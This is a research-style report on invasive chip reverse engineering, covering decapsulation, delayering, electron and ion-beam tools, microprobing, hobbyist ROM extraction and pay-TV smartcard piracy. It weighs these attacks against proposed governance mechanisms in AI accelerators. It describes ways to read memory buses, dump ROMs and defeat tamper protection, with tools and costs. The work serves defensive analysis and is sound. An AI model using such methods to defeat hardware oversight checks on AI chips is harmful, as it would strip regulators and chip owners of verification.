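# Invasive reverse engineering of semiconductors: what state laboratories, criminals and hobbyists can do

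## How chips are opened and who opens them

Invasive reverse engineering of a semiconductor means opening a finished chip and then reading, probing or rewiring the circuits inside it. Manufacturers do it to find out why a part failed, companies do it to check whether a rival has copied their design, and pirates do it to clone products or steal keys. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, note that many countries allow it for research, education and competitive analysis, and that some firms sell it as a service. They also hold that it always succeeds given enough resources, but that it is unclear how much time and money it takes to extract a given piece of information. Nobody had a sound way to measure that when they wrote, partly because so much of the work consists of an analyst interpreting images.

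Who can open a chip now matters for policy because some researchers propose building governance features into AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. These features would enforce rules about a chip's use or prove compliance with them, for example by checking a licence or proving the chip's location. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security mostly protects users against outsiders, but with governance features the attacker may be the user, who has the chip in their own building.

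### Inside the package

The package is the part soldered to a circuit board. It contains the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Fine bonding wires or solder bumps connect the die to the contacts outside. The transistors, the switches that do the computing, occupy a thin zone at one face of the silicon. The manufacturer builds layers of metal tracks in insulating material above them and connects the layers with small vertical plugs called vias. A hard passivation layer seals the top.

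Microcontrollers and smartcard chips of the early 2000s had two to four metal layers and features of 250 to 500 nanometres, according to Skorobogatov's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Semi-invasive attacks* (2005). Newer chips have more layers and finer features, and each new manufacturing generation, or process node, is named with a smaller figure in nanometres. In a chip with many layers, metal covers about 99 per cent of the surface, so an attacker looking from above sees very little. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, however, so an attacker can look through the back of the die instead. Optical probing, which uses infrared light to read the state of transistors, depends on this. AI accelerators add a further obstacle because one package may hold several dies side by side.

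Chips store secrets in several kinds of memory. The factory fixes the contents of mask ROM in the physical layout, so a clear enough image of the transistors often reveals the data. Some manufacturers prevent this by using transistors that look alike and differ only in the voltage at which they switch. Device makers can program fuses and antifuses once, after manufacture, to hold a key or a setting. Flash memory stores data as electric charge, keeps it without power and can be rewritten many times. *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (Skorobogatov, 2011) describes flash as the usual place for passwords and encryption keys. Registers and static RAM hold the data the chip is using while the power is on, including keys just loaded from safer storage.

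A secret has to travel from its storage cell to the circuit that uses it, and the wires along the way are often easier to read than the cell. Settings have the same weakness. Many chips read a security fuse once at power-up and copy the result into a register, so an attacker who can change the register doesn't need to alter the fuse. An AI chip with a licence check would depend on the same sort of parts. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip keeps the licence issuer's public key and its own identity number in memory that nobody should be able to alter, though neither has to be secret. A private key, which a chip uses to sign reports about itself, must be both secret and unaltered.

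### Non-invasive, semi-invasive and invasive attacks

Skorobogatov sorts attacks by how far they go into the chip. In a non-invasive attack, the package stays closed and the attacker watches or manipulates the supply voltage, the clock and the signals at the pins. In one of his examples, a Freescale microcontroller compared an eight-byte password one byte at a time and drew a visibly different current when a byte was right. An attacker therefore needed at most 256 tries for each byte, or 2,048 in all, which Skorobogatov says took under ten minutes. Without that leak, the attacker would have had to search some 18 billion billion passwords. Attacks of this kind usually leave no trace, so the owner of a stolen key may never learn that it should be revoked.

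An invasive attack goes through the passivation layer and touches, cuts or strips the circuit. It takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory. According to Skorobogatov's *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019), invasive attacks give the attacker almost unlimited ability to extract information, but they always leave traces and often destroy the chip.

Semi-invasive attacks, a category that Skorobogatov helped to introduce, fall between non-invasive and invasive ones. The attacker opens the package but leaves the passivation layer intact and makes no electrical contact with the wires inside. One example is laser fault injection, in which a pulse of light makes a running chip skip or miscompute a step. The chip usually still works afterwards, and the tools cost far less than those in a full invasive laboratory.

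Attackers often begin with invasive methods, on chips they are willing to lose, and use what they learn to design a cheap attack that others can repeat. They start this way because invasive work needs little prior knowledge of the target and proceeds in much the same way on very different products, whereas a non-invasive attack usually requires detailed knowledge of the processor and its software. People without a laboratory may therefore later be able to attack a chip that only a well-equipped laboratory can open.

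### The tools, what they destroy and what they cost

Decapsulation removes the package and exposes the die. Laboratories do it with chemicals, by mechanical grinding, or both. Fyrbiak and colleagues describe the chemical route as typical, because the passivation layer protects the front of the die while the chemicals remove the plastic. Decapsulation destroys the package and may destroy the bonding wires, which matters if the chip has to run again. For modern chips, Skorobogatov recommends exposing the back of the die and calls that preparation simple and inexpensive, though small packages and those with a grid of solder balls are harder to open. Decapsulation is the cheapest invasive step and needs little beyond basic workshop or chemistry equipment and a microscope. Skorobogatov's 2005 estimate of under £10,000 for a complete second-hand set of invasive tools must include this equipment.

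Delayering removes a chip's wiring layers one at a time, by some combination of chemical etching, plasma etching and polishing, so that each can be imaged under a microscope. The process destroys the die, leaving only the images as a record of the circuit. The hard part is keeping a very thin, very wide surface flat, which is much easier if the operator knows in advance which region matters and can ignore the rest. Fyrbiak and colleagues warn that a single scratch from a speck of dust can ruin the sample, so an attacker wants several identical chips. They give no price for delayering, but the money goes on etching and polishing equipment, instruments that measure how much of a layer is left, and an experienced operator.

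A scanning electron microscope (SEM) then photographs each layer with a beam of electrons, because the features of modern chips are too small for visible light to resolve. Wires, vias and insulation appear at different brightnesses. Each picture covers only a small area, so software stitches many together and traces the wires. An analyst identifies each type of logic gate once by hand, and image processing finds the remaining copies. The result is a netlist, the list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. The chip loses material during delayering, not during imaging. Skorobogatov wrote in 2005 that the prices of specialist microscopes for chip analysis had fallen far enough for an attacker with about £50,000 to afford them, and O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes are still getting cheaper.

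A focused ion beam (FIB) instrument uses a beam of charged atoms a few nanometres wide to cut a chip's wires, lay down new metal, or open a narrow shaft to a buried wire and bring its signal up to a pad at the surface. Engineers call such changes circuit edits. The beam destroys only the areas the operator targets or hits by mistake, and the chip can survive. In 2011 Skorobogatov gave the precision as 10 nanometres. In 2005 he wrote that a modern machine cost less than £500,000 and an old second-hand one less than £50,000. His article *Copy Protection in Modern Microcontrollers*, on research from 1996 to 2000, reported that companies all over the world rented out machine time for a few hundred dollars an hour. For his thesis, he borrowed a machine from another Cambridge department.

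Microprobing puts fine needles on the wires of a running chip to read the signals or force them. The attacker opens small windows in the passivation layer, the chip's protective coat, usually with a laser, and watches the bus, the bundle of wires along which the processor fetches data from memory. This damages the package and a few patches of the coat and leaves visible evidence, but the chip usually still works. Smaller wires are harder to probe, and Skorobogatov rated needles of limited use at 350 nanometres and below, unless an ion beam first builds larger pads for them. The set of tools costing under £10,000, with a second-hand microscope and home-made needle positioners, was for this kind of work.

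All of these prices are about twenty years old or older, and they were rough even then. The earlier article and the thesis both give ten thousand for a set of tools and half a million for the same model of ion-beam machine, but one uses dollars and the other pounds, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude. According to Skorobogatov, second-hand instruments could not handle the most modern chips of 2005 but worked well enough on devices more than five years old.

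A rating scale that IBM engineers published in 1991 links such sums to the chips they open. Skorobogatov restates it with costs in pounds:

| Protection level | Cost to the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No special tools | Microcontroller with external memory |
| Low | Equipment up to £1,000 | Microcontroller with unprotected memory and an unpublished programming method |
| Moderate-low | Equipment up to £3,000 | Microcontroller open to power analysis |
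| Moderate | Equipment up to £30,000 | Old smartcard chip |
| Moderate-high | Equipment up to £150,000 | Smartcard chip with advanced protection (as of 2005) |
| High | Possibly over £1 million in total | Cryptographic module of a certification authority |

A chip does not keep its place on this scale, because tools get cheaper and researchers find new attacks.

### Reading, understanding and changing

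People open chips for different purposes, and the difficulty depends heavily on the purpose. One is to read a secret, such as a key. The chip can be destroyed in the process, as long as the attacker gets the secret out first. One success is enough if every unit of a product holds the same key, but the attacker has to start again with every unit if each has its own. O'Gara and colleagues worry that someone could copy a private key from an AI chip and use it to report false information.

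Understanding a design takes more analysis but less care with any single sample, because the attacker can ruin as many chips as they can afford. What they learn holds for every chip of the same design. Skorobogatov observed that a manufacturer usually uses the same implementation of its protection across a whole chip family, so the knowledge often applies to other chips in the family.

The hardest task is changing a circuit that must keep working. The attacker first has to know which wire to cut, and that generally requires understanding the design. They cannot delayer a chip they want to use, so they must reach the wire through or around everything on top of it. A mistake ruins the chip, and the work has to be repeated on each new one. The edit itself can be tiny. Skorobogatov describes cutting a single connection in a microcontroller so that the processor steps through its own memory and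 outputs the contents. But that chip had to run only long enough to be read. An AI accelerator with its licence check disabled has to run for months or years, drawing hundreds of watts at gigahertz clock speeds, and shed the heat through a package that has been opened.

### First-time cost and repeat cost

It follows that a single price for an attack can mislead. First-time cost is what it takes to develop the attack, including the ruined samples, the analysis and the false starts. Repeat cost is what it takes to carry the attack out on each further chip. Yield, the share of attacked chips on which the attack succeeds and, where needed, leaves the chip working, connects the two. If F is the first-time cost, R the repeat cost per attempt, y the yield and P the price of a chip, and if every failure kills the chip, then n successfully altered chips cost on average

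C(n) = F + (n / y) × R + n × ((1 − y) / y) × P

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing an attack costs $1 million, each attempt costs $3,000 and each chip $30,000, and that four attempts in five succeed while the rest destroy the chip. Altering one chip then costs about $1,011,000 on average, nearly all of it for development. Altering ten thousand costs $113.5 million. Development is less than one per cent of that, and the destroyed chips cost twice as much as the attempts themselves. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators as an example of what a frontier AI developer trains on. At that scale, a defender who cannot prevent an attack may still benefit from keeping the cost of each attempt high and the yield low.

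The first-time cost is a smaller burden for some attackers than for others. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes that state hackers build and maintain capabilities they can use many times, so one more operation costs them much less than developing it from nothing. The same applies to a state laboratory that already owns the instruments for opening chips and employs the people to use them.

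### Who the attackers are

The 1991 IBM article also supplied the classification of attackers that chip engineers still quote. Class I, clever outsiders, have limited knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment, and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training, potential access to most of the system and often very good instruments. Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of complementary specialists, use the most advanced tools and design new attacks, and may hire people from Class II.

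RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* uses a finer scale of five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), designed to describe attackers who try to steal trained AI models. OC1 is one person with limited professional expertise in information security, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one broadly capable person with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and this level also includes insiders. OC4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state-level institutions. OC5 covers their top-priority operations, with roughly 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five levels.

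Neither scale fits chip laboratories exactly. RAND's budgets cover a single operation and leave out infrastructure the attacker already has, which for a state could include a whole failure-analysis laboratory. RAND's experts also agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national-security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any estimate of what states can do with chips likewise lacks information about secret attacks.

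Dividing attackers by motive is coarser but suits the published cases better. Hobbyists spend their own money and time. Criminals spend only while they expect the attack to be profitable. State attackers have standing laboratories and don't need to make a profit. Roughly, hobbyists fall in IBM's Class I and RAND's first two steps, criminal groups in Class II or III and around OC3, and states in Class III and the top two steps. University researchers and commercial laboratories fit none of the three motives, yet much of the public evidence comes from them. Skorobogatov thought the best-equipped laboratories were unlikely to give their results away or work for untrustworthy customers, since they generally collaborate with large manufacturers or governments or are funded by them. If he is right, attackers differ in their access to such laboratories at least as much as in skill.

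### Words for protection

Manufacturers use the terms for tamper protection loosely. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond the budget of some relevant attackers but not all of them, and tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker could afford to defeat it. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that somebody has attacked the device, but does not prevent the attack. A tamper-respondent measure acts when it detects an attack, for instance by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure. The active shield, a mesh of signal-carrying wires over a chip that triggers a response when someone cuts it, is tamper-respondent.

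Whether tamper evidence, resistance or response is useful depends on the attacker's situation. Tamper evidence works only if an inspector can reach the chip and the owner minds being caught, and O'Gara and colleagues explicitly allow for attackers who spend heavily and don't care about discovery. Only resistance and response help against such attackers. Response can also harm honest owners, because in a cluster of thousands of accelerators, even a very low rate of false alarms could interrupt training runs that nobody had tampered with.

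## Hobbyists who photograph chip dies

Some chip packages can be opened with a chisel. Ken Shirriff, who blogs about historical computer hardware, popped the metal cap off a Motorola 6820, an interface chip from the time of the Apple I computer, to expose the die. His guide, *Creating high resolution integrated circuit die photos with Hugin or ICE* (2015), explains how to photograph a die in sections through a microscope and join the pictures with panorama software. Photographing a die is about the least an attacker can do, and it already shows the chip's layout. In *Interesting BiCMOS circuits in the Pentium, reverse-engineered* (2025), Shirriff labels the main functional blocks on a die photograph of Intel's 1993 processor.

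Most chips are packaged in plastic, which is usually removed with acid. Visual 6502, a project that photographs and traces early microprocessors, prefers chips with a metal lid or a ceramic shell and takes plastic ones to a local laboratory with proper equipment, according to NESdev's *The reverse engineering process*. *Practical Methods for Decapping Chips*, a guide from the security consultancy NetSPI for people without such equipment, uses no acids.

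### Who does it, and with what

John McMaster's wiki siliconpr0n collects techniques for opening chips, tracing their circuits and getting around their protection, and it lists archives of die images. It warns that many of the procedures are extremely dangerous for untrained people.

Zeptobars (2020) describes the equipment in more detail. Mikhail Svarichevsky, who worked in software, started the site in 2012. Handheld microscopes proved useless, so he paid $1,600 for a Chinese metallurgical microscope, which lights opaque samples from above. He spent the next seven years replacing its lenses, camera and lamp, partly with supporters' money, and in 2019 bought a used Olympus that he called a major investment. By 2015 he had finished reverse engineering the KR580VM80A, the processor of his first computer. In 2020 he still hoped to add mechanical delayering, an electron microscope and the ability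 to read certain kinds of ROM.

Arcade-game preservationists have a more practical motive, which is to copy the programs stored in the chips of old game boards before the boards fail. Emulation General Wiki describes CAPS0ff as probably the biggest group that opens such chips, and donations pay for much of the work. The group photographs the memory, then uses software to read the bits or has volunteers type them in. CAPS0ff's *Sega 315-5XXX ULAs* (2017) and the posts around it describe a batch of Sega chips in which the quality of the readings began to fall. The group found that the manufacturer had slightly shrunk the process between two versions of the part, so it cleaned the smaller dies and photographed some again at 100x instead of 20x.

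The same group's work on the Taito C-Chip, a protection module with several dies in one package, shows that even for amateurs an attack can be easier to repeat than to develop. The group photographed the processor's built-in ROM and found a test mode that should have released the game's program. The test mode worked in an emulator but failed on the real hardware. The group then cut out the memory die and rewired it, which yielded half the contents. By March 2018 it had a working method that took about three hours a module, according to CAPS0ff's *taito c chip data by lobotomy* (2018), though the method destroyed every module it was used on.

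Some amateurs go beyond photography and inject faults with home-built laser rigs. Hobbyists have also attacked the RP2350, a current microcontroller.

### Reading the Pentium II's microcode

In 2020, the year before he joined Intel, Peter Bosch used photographs of the Intel Pentium II's die to read its microcode, the low-level steps into which the processor breaks down its more complicated instructions. Intel stored the microcode in mask ROM on the die and did not publish it.

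Bosch does not name a process node, but Intel made the first Pentium IIs at 350 nanometres and later versions at 250 nanometres. He worked from photographs of both. He read the bits from photographs of a later chip that another enthusiast had etched down to bare silicon. His posts from the time, collected in *Pentium II Microcode*, identify this chip as a "Dixon", but his August 2026 write-up on pbx.sh shows a "Deschutes". For the surrounding circuitry he photographed an early version himself, because it had larger features and a package that suited him better. *Microscope hacks* (Bosch, 2022) describes how he built the microscope from borrowed and donated instruments, parts from a university's electronic waste, and four cheap piezo speakers that moved the focus.

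The bits were visible because Intel had left out the transistor wherever a bit was not set, and etching left each remaining transistor as a raised island. Neighbouring rows shared a contact, so a pair of cells could take four shapes, each standing for two bits. Bosch first tried Rompar, a free program that separates ones from zeros by brightness. It failed because the image resolution was too low, and sharper photographs showed that only the edges of the islands stood out anyway.

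He therefore wrote his own program, PLAdecode. The user marks some examples of each shape by hand. For every other cell, the program averages the brightness along the direction that carries no information, which reduces noise and leaves a curve c across the cell. It compares this with an average curve r for each shape k and picks the shape with the smallest squared difference:

k* = argmin over k of Σᵢ (cᵢ − rₖ,ᵢ)²

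Writing the first version of the software took about nine days. Bosch then needed two more to read some 100,000 bits of the logic arrays that decode instructions. The main ROM took longer because he confirmed every bit himself. He divided it into twelve blocks and spent six to eight hours on each pair, so the whole ROM would have taken 36 to 48 hours. He transcribed about 78 kibibytes of mask ROM, or some 50,000 bits a block. The software made only 10 to 20 errors a block, an error rate of one in several thousand bits.

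Finding the order of the bits took far longer. Intel's wiring shuffled the columns as they left the memory through three different kinds of readout circuit, then shuffled them again on the bus. To follow the wires, Bosch had to remove metal layers, and in June he wrote that he couldn't do this consistently without degrading the sample. He traced many of the wires by hand from blurred pictures. By early September, six months after he started, he had placed all but three columns of one half of the ROM. An old Intel optimisation manual that listed some of the micro-instructions helped him work out their format. In a comment under leotravis10's post of *Notes on the Pentium's microcode circuitry* (2025), Shirriff similarly wrote that reading the original Pentium's bits from photographs would be tedious but straightforward, and that the hard part is working out what they mean.

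In October 2020 Bosch's work led to an attack that no longer needed a microscope. He found the routine that loads Intel's microcode updates, broke its weak encryption and wrote his own updates. One of them copied out the complete ROM of a different Pentium II inside an old Windows 98 computer, as he reports in the second part of *Pentium II Microcode*. Hobbyists can therefore follow the route Skorobogatov described, using invasive work to develop a cheap attack. But the Pentium II was more than twenty years old by then, and the secret was a program shared by every chip of the same version. Photographs of this kind would not have revealed a key that each chip stored as electric charge.

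### A probing station for 2,400 euros

Microprobing can read data that photographs cannot show, because a running chip has to fetch that data over wires. Philipp Maier and Karsten Nohl of the security firm SRLabs showed a cheap probing station at the 29th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, in December 2012. The components priced in their *Low-Cost Chip Microprobing* total €2,420: €2,000 for an old optical microscope, €300 for a micropositioner that moves the needle, €50 in parts for an amplifier and €70 for a movable stage.

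An attacker can read out the memory of a simple processor with two needles. One needle keeps the processor from jumping, so that it steps through its whole memory. The other reads the bus, one line at a time. The security checks in the chip's software don't prevent this, because the processor never acts on them.

The station works best on the top metal layer of older chips whose surface the manufacturer did not polish flat, where a hard needle can scratch through the protective glass. Polished chips need a more expensive laser, which is not included in the €2,420. Using it takes practice, because a badly placed shot can short the wires and destroy the chip. The cheap microscope leaves only 2 millimetres for the needle between lens and chip, compared with 2 centimetres on a purpose-built one. For small or buried wires, Maier and Nohl used a focused ion beam. They concluded that cheap tools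 are enough for simple controllers but not for smartcards, and added that active shields slow ion-beam work but do not prevent it.

### What visible light can resolve

A lens cannot separate lines that lie too close together, however much it magnifies. For a repeating pattern the smallest distance from one line to the next is roughly

d = λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In green light of 550 nanometres, Bosch's first 40x lens, with an aperture of 0.65, could separate lines about 420 nanometres apart. An immersion lens, which works with a drop of liquid between glass and sample, does better. The best one that Zeptobars lists has an aperture of 1.35, which brings the limit down to about 200 nanometres. Violet light would bring it to about 150.

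These distances can't be compared directly with node names, because the tightest wires on chips from the 1990s and early 2000s typically repeat at two and a half to three times the figure in the name. A modest dry lens can therefore resolve the wires on a 250-nanometre chip, but can barely resolve those on a 180-nanometre chip. At 130 nanometres the wires repeat every 325 to 390 nanometres, which requires a very good lens, and at 90 nanometres even the best immersion lens is close to its limit. At 65 nanometres and below, the lowest layers are too fine to trace with an optical microscope. This fits the experience of Bosch, who struggled to make out the gates of a 350-nanometre chip with the 40x lens but saw them clearly with a 100x immersion lens.

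The limit matters less in two cases. Reading a ROM only requires seeing whether something is present in each cell, and a cell is usually wider than the finest wire spacing. The top metal layers are also much coarser than the bottom ones, so anyone can take an attractive picture of a modern chip without being able to follow its logic. Microscopy UK, a site for amateur microscopists, likewise says that modern chips are still interesting to look at but that reverse engineering them in detail requires an electron microscope. The finest wires in a current AI accelerator repeat every few tens of nanometres, several times too close for any visible-light lens to separate.

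Hobbyists can sometimes get electron microscopes. *Electron microscopes* (Bosch and Cywinski, 2022) describes how a few friends set up a laboratory with cheap online purchases and scrap. But an electron beam shows only the surface of a sample (bunniestudios, *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*), so the owner still has to delayer the chip.

### What has become cheaper

Svarichevsky's first usable microscope cost $1,600 in 2012. In December 2024, Baas priced the parts for a largely 3D-printed one with 100x to 1,000x magnification at under $110 (*3d printed microscope*). He wrote for general users, but chip photographers also have to light the sample from above. A contributor to the forum thread *How to beautifully photograph silicon chips in DIY style?* found a lamp attachment for about $7 and expected it to work. Neither setup will match a used Olympus, but a beginner can now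 see a die without spending much.

Software has also cut the labour. Travis Goodspeed, a reverse engineer, wrote a free program after the existing ones frustrated him. He recalls in *A Mask ROM Bit Extraction Tool* that his first method for sorting bits into rows took twenty minutes on a hundred thousand bits, while the final one handles several hundred thousand almost instantly. An older tool by McMaster tries many possible bit orders until the result looks like a program, and succeeds on about half of its targets. In *A Disassembler for ROM Recovery*, at the Recon conference in June 2025, Goodspeed presented software that grades each candidate by how plausible its instructions are. This software addresses the stage on which Bosch spent his summer, although the wiring of a Pentium II is much more tangled than that of a small microcontroller.

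Delayering has not improved to the same degree. IOActive (2024), a security firm, exposed a mask ROM with a polishing table and a jig that it considered within reach of "a skilled and motivated hobbyist". But in January 2025 Noopy wrote in *Decapping and Chip-Documentation*, a forum thread, that he knew of no hobbyist who could strip a chip cleanly from layer to layer. He did not count Shirriff's Pentium pictures as an exception, because Shirriff had ground down only one area of the die. IOActive and Noopy can both be right, because a ROM's bits lie in one layer of one small region, whereas recovering a whole circuit requires every layer across the whole die.

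### Is there a hobbyist community?

In *SoK*, a survey of 187 peer-reviewed papers, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) claim that hardware reverse engineering lacks "a broad hobbyist community" that could drive tool development and share knowledge, as happens with software. They conclude that academic research is the main way public capability advances.

The survey could not have tested this, because it left out everything without peer review, and hobbyists publish on blogs, wikis and forums and at conferences. Its findings on academic tools also weaken the contrast. Only 30 of the papers came with published data or software, and the key results could be reproduced for seven. Rompar, PLAdecode and Goodspeed's program are all free to download, and PLAdecode began as a modified copy of Rompar, which is the kind of incremental improvement the survey finds missing. Hobbyists also divide the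 work. Shirriff's *Examining the silicon dies of the Intel 386 processor* (2023) uses a die photograph by Antoine Bercovici, much as Bosch relied on other people's pictures.

The word "broad" is easier to defend. Noopy's thread had drawn about 84,000 views, but the same few people keep producing the tools and analyses. The page for *chip reverse engineering*, a project at the hackerspace brmlab, lists the same person as its founder and only interested member. The survey also defines the field as recovering and analysing netlists, which is much narrower than photographing dies or reading ROMs. Amateurs have recovered and analysed netlists for old processors such as the KR580VM80A. For recent chips, the survey puts the cost of preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars, and nothing the hobbyists have published contradicts this.

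## Pay-television smartcards and criminal laboratories

The best public evidence about criminals who pay specialists to open chips comes from pay television. From the mid-1990s to about 2010, pirates obtained the secrets in broadcasters' smartcards and sold forged cards that unlocked the channels without a subscription. Lawsuits and prosecutions revealed some of their budgets, though many witnesses were former pirates, and one side was paying some of them.

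### What the card protected

A satellite broadcaster sends the same signal to every home within reach, so it scrambles the picture and gives each subscriber a smartcard, a plastic card with a small processor inside. Kuhn (2002) describes how this worked in VideoCrypt, a system of the 1990s. The broadcast carried 32-byte messages alongside the picture. Every 2.5 seconds the card turned a message into a 60-bit number, the control word, which the decoder needed to unscramble the picture.

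Every subscriber to a channel receives the same messages and needs the same control words, so every card has to be able to do the same secret calculation. Anyone who extracts the secret from one card can write it into any number of others. The messages also carried blacklists of cards that should stop working, but a forger could leave out the function that obeyed them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, described the basic difficulty as one in which customers have the master key at home but the operator doesn't trust them with it. The owner of an AI accelerator with a governance feature would be in a similar position.

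Sales of forged cards paid for further extractions. In Canada, where pirating American satellite channels was not considered illegal until 2002, dealers pooled about $50,000 at a time to hire someone to reverse engineer the latest card, according to Wired's *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* (2008). They sold the copies for about $200 each and split the profit with the engineers. Christopher Tarnovsky, who worked for such dealers, claimed that they could make $400,000 in a weekend. Ron Ereiser, the dealer who hired him, agreed that the trade was lucrative but called talk of millions in a month "an absolute crock".

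Broadcasters responded by sending signals that disabled forged cards. Tarnovsky said that Ereiser offered him $20,000 to repair the damage. Tarnovsky later changed sides, and says he created a countermeasure that reached the pirate cards in about 60 pieces over two months and destroyed tens of thousands of them just before the 2001 Super Bowl. Pirates soon found a way to revive the cards. Measures like this shortened the time in which a pirate could earn money from an extracted secret, though they did not make the secret harder to extract.

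### Tapping the memory bus

The standard public account of how pirates opened these cards is Kömmerling and Kuhn's *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, presented at a workshop in May 1999. They wrote that since about 1994 attackers had reverse engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay television, and later in American and Asian systems. Most cards then had two metal layers and features of 500 to 1,000 nanometres, so an optical microscope and fine needles were enough for most of the work.

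Attackers put needles on the memory bus because reading each memory cell directly is usually impractical, except in ROM. The bus usually has more than twenty data and address lines, too many to touch at once. An attacker can instead replay the same recorded message to the card, move two to four needles to different lines between runs, and combine the signals recorded in each run.

A card could in principle detect the repetition by counting its transactions. Kömmerling and Kuhn explain that pay-television cards did not do this because the counter would wear out their memory. The card would have to write each new count to permanent memory, or an attacker could reset the counter by cutting the power. Some cards handled more than a thousand exchanges an hour, and each memory cell survived only 10,000 to a million writes. At a thousand writes an hour, the cells would wear out in ten hours to six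 weeks.

Listening to a card's bus reveals only the data the card reads, so broadcasters stored several keys and versions of the algorithm in each card and switched between them every few weeks. Unused keys and algorithms stayed off the bus until a signed message from the broadcaster activated them. Some card programmers accidentally undid this protection by making the card check its entire memory after every reset, which sent all the secrets across the bus.

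For other cards, attackers suppressed the processor's jumps so that it stepped through its whole memory, a method Maier and Nohl still used thirteen years later. This works because the addresses come from the program counter, a register that increases by one after each instruction unless a jump changes it. Maier and Nohl needed a second needle to suppress the jumps, but a small permanent cut in the circuit has the same effect, and Kömmerling and Kuhn point out in their slides that one needle is then enough. The processor reads the same addresses in the same order on every run, so the needle can record one bus line per run and collect all eight bits of every byte in eight runs.

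A new probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the most expensive cost more than $100,000. A laser for opening the protective coat cost roughly the same. Second-hand tools cost far less, so a dealers' fund of $50,000 could cover a modest laboratory and some of the specialist's time. Kömmerling and Kuhn had often seen pirates follow an invasive attack with a cheap attack that worked within seconds on other cards of the same type.

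### The countermeasures of 1999

Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed several defences that would add little to the cost of a card. One, aimed at the single-needle method, would replace the ordinary program counter with a seven-bit counter and a separate register that only a jump could change. The address would be the sum of the two, and the processor would reset if the seven-bit counter reached its limit. An attacker who disabled the card's jumps could then read no more than about 128 bytes at a time. Software could add the extra jumps that legitimate programs would need. Kömmerling and Kuhn expected attackers to respond by tampering with the loops in which programs read data.

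Manufacturers built test circuits into each chip and disabled them by blowing a fuse, but attackers reconnected the fuse and used these circuits to copy out the memory. A second proposal, from Kömmerling and Kuhn, was to put essential parts of the test circuits on the strips between neighbouring dies, which the saw destroys when it cuts up the wafer.

They also wanted the chip to skip clock cycles at random, mainly to frustrate attacks that depend on knowing exactly when an instruction runs. After c ticks of the external clock, the number of steps the processor has completed is close to a normal distribution with mean c/4 and standard deviation √c/4. After 1,000 ticks, it has completed about 250 steps, with a standard deviation of about 8, and the total is almost certainly between 200 and 300. The attacker can no longer predict exactly when an instruction will run, but the card still finishes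 in time to unscramble the picture.

They recommended a tamper sensor design in which the processor cannot start until the sensor passes a test, so an attacker who disconnects the sensor also disables the chip. The sensors in the cards they examined were much weaker. In one product, breaking the protective mesh only set a flag for the card's software to check, which is little use once the attacker has stopped the software from running normally.

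Even so, Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection against a carefully planned attack with a focused ion beam. A smartcard has no battery, so an attacker can disable the mechanism that erases its secrets before switching the card on. They considered erasure highly effective, however, in larger modules that keep their secrets in battery-powered memory.

### Canal+, EchoStar and NDS

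Oliver Kömmerling wrote about the industry and also worked in it. From 1996 he was a consultant for NDS, a British-Israeli company that made cards for News Corporation's satellite channels and for the American broadcaster DirecTV. He told an Australian newspaper that he helped set up the company's research laboratory in Haifa and trained all the engineers there, as Chenoweth (2002) reports in *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers*. NDS owned 40 per cent of his security firm.

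In March 2002 the French broadcaster Canal+ sued NDS in California, alleging that the Haifa laboratory had extracted the code from Canal+ cards and that NDS had arranged for it to appear on a piracy website in March 1999. Forged cards became widespread in Italy later in 1999. *Satellite Espionage?* (Leonard, 2003) reports that pre-tax losses at Canal+'s Italian service rose from $187 million in 1999 to $255 million in 2000, though these figures do not separate piracy from other causes.

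In a sworn statement supporting Canal+, Kömmerling said he had received a summary of the extracted code in early 1999 and later recognised the file on the website. He also said that NDS employees had told him where it came from. NDS denied the allegations and called the suit a competitor's attempt to excuse its own incompetence. No court decided who was right, because Canal+'s parent company sold the Italian service to News Corporation and agreed to drop the suit as part of the deal.

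EchoStar, the owner of the American broadcaster Dish Network, and its card supplier NagraStar took a similar complaint to trial in April 2008. Zetter (2008), in *Rupert Murdoch Firm Goes on Trial for Alleged Tech Sabotage*, writes that NDS engineers reportedly cracked the NagraStar card in late 1997 after about six months' work with an electron microscope. NDS did not dispute extracting the code and said that any company would reverse engineer a rival's product, but it denied passing the results to pirates. EchoStar blamed NDS and Tarnovsky, by then an NDS employee, for instructions that appeared online in December 2000. Tarnovsky denied responsibility.

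The jury largely sided with NDS, rejecting the claims that it had engaged in racketeering and broken the federal law against circumventing copy protection. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Permanent Injunction* (2008) identifies the one violation that EchoStar proved, a test in November 2000 in which Tarnovsky received EchoStar's signal without permission. Judge David Carter added that both sides had admitted to such testing and indicated that it was pervasive in the industry. The court's *Amended Final Judgment* (2012) awarded the plaintiffs less than $2,000 in all and ordered them to pay NDS $17.9 million in legal fees. EchoStar had replaced more than nine million cards, according to Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008).

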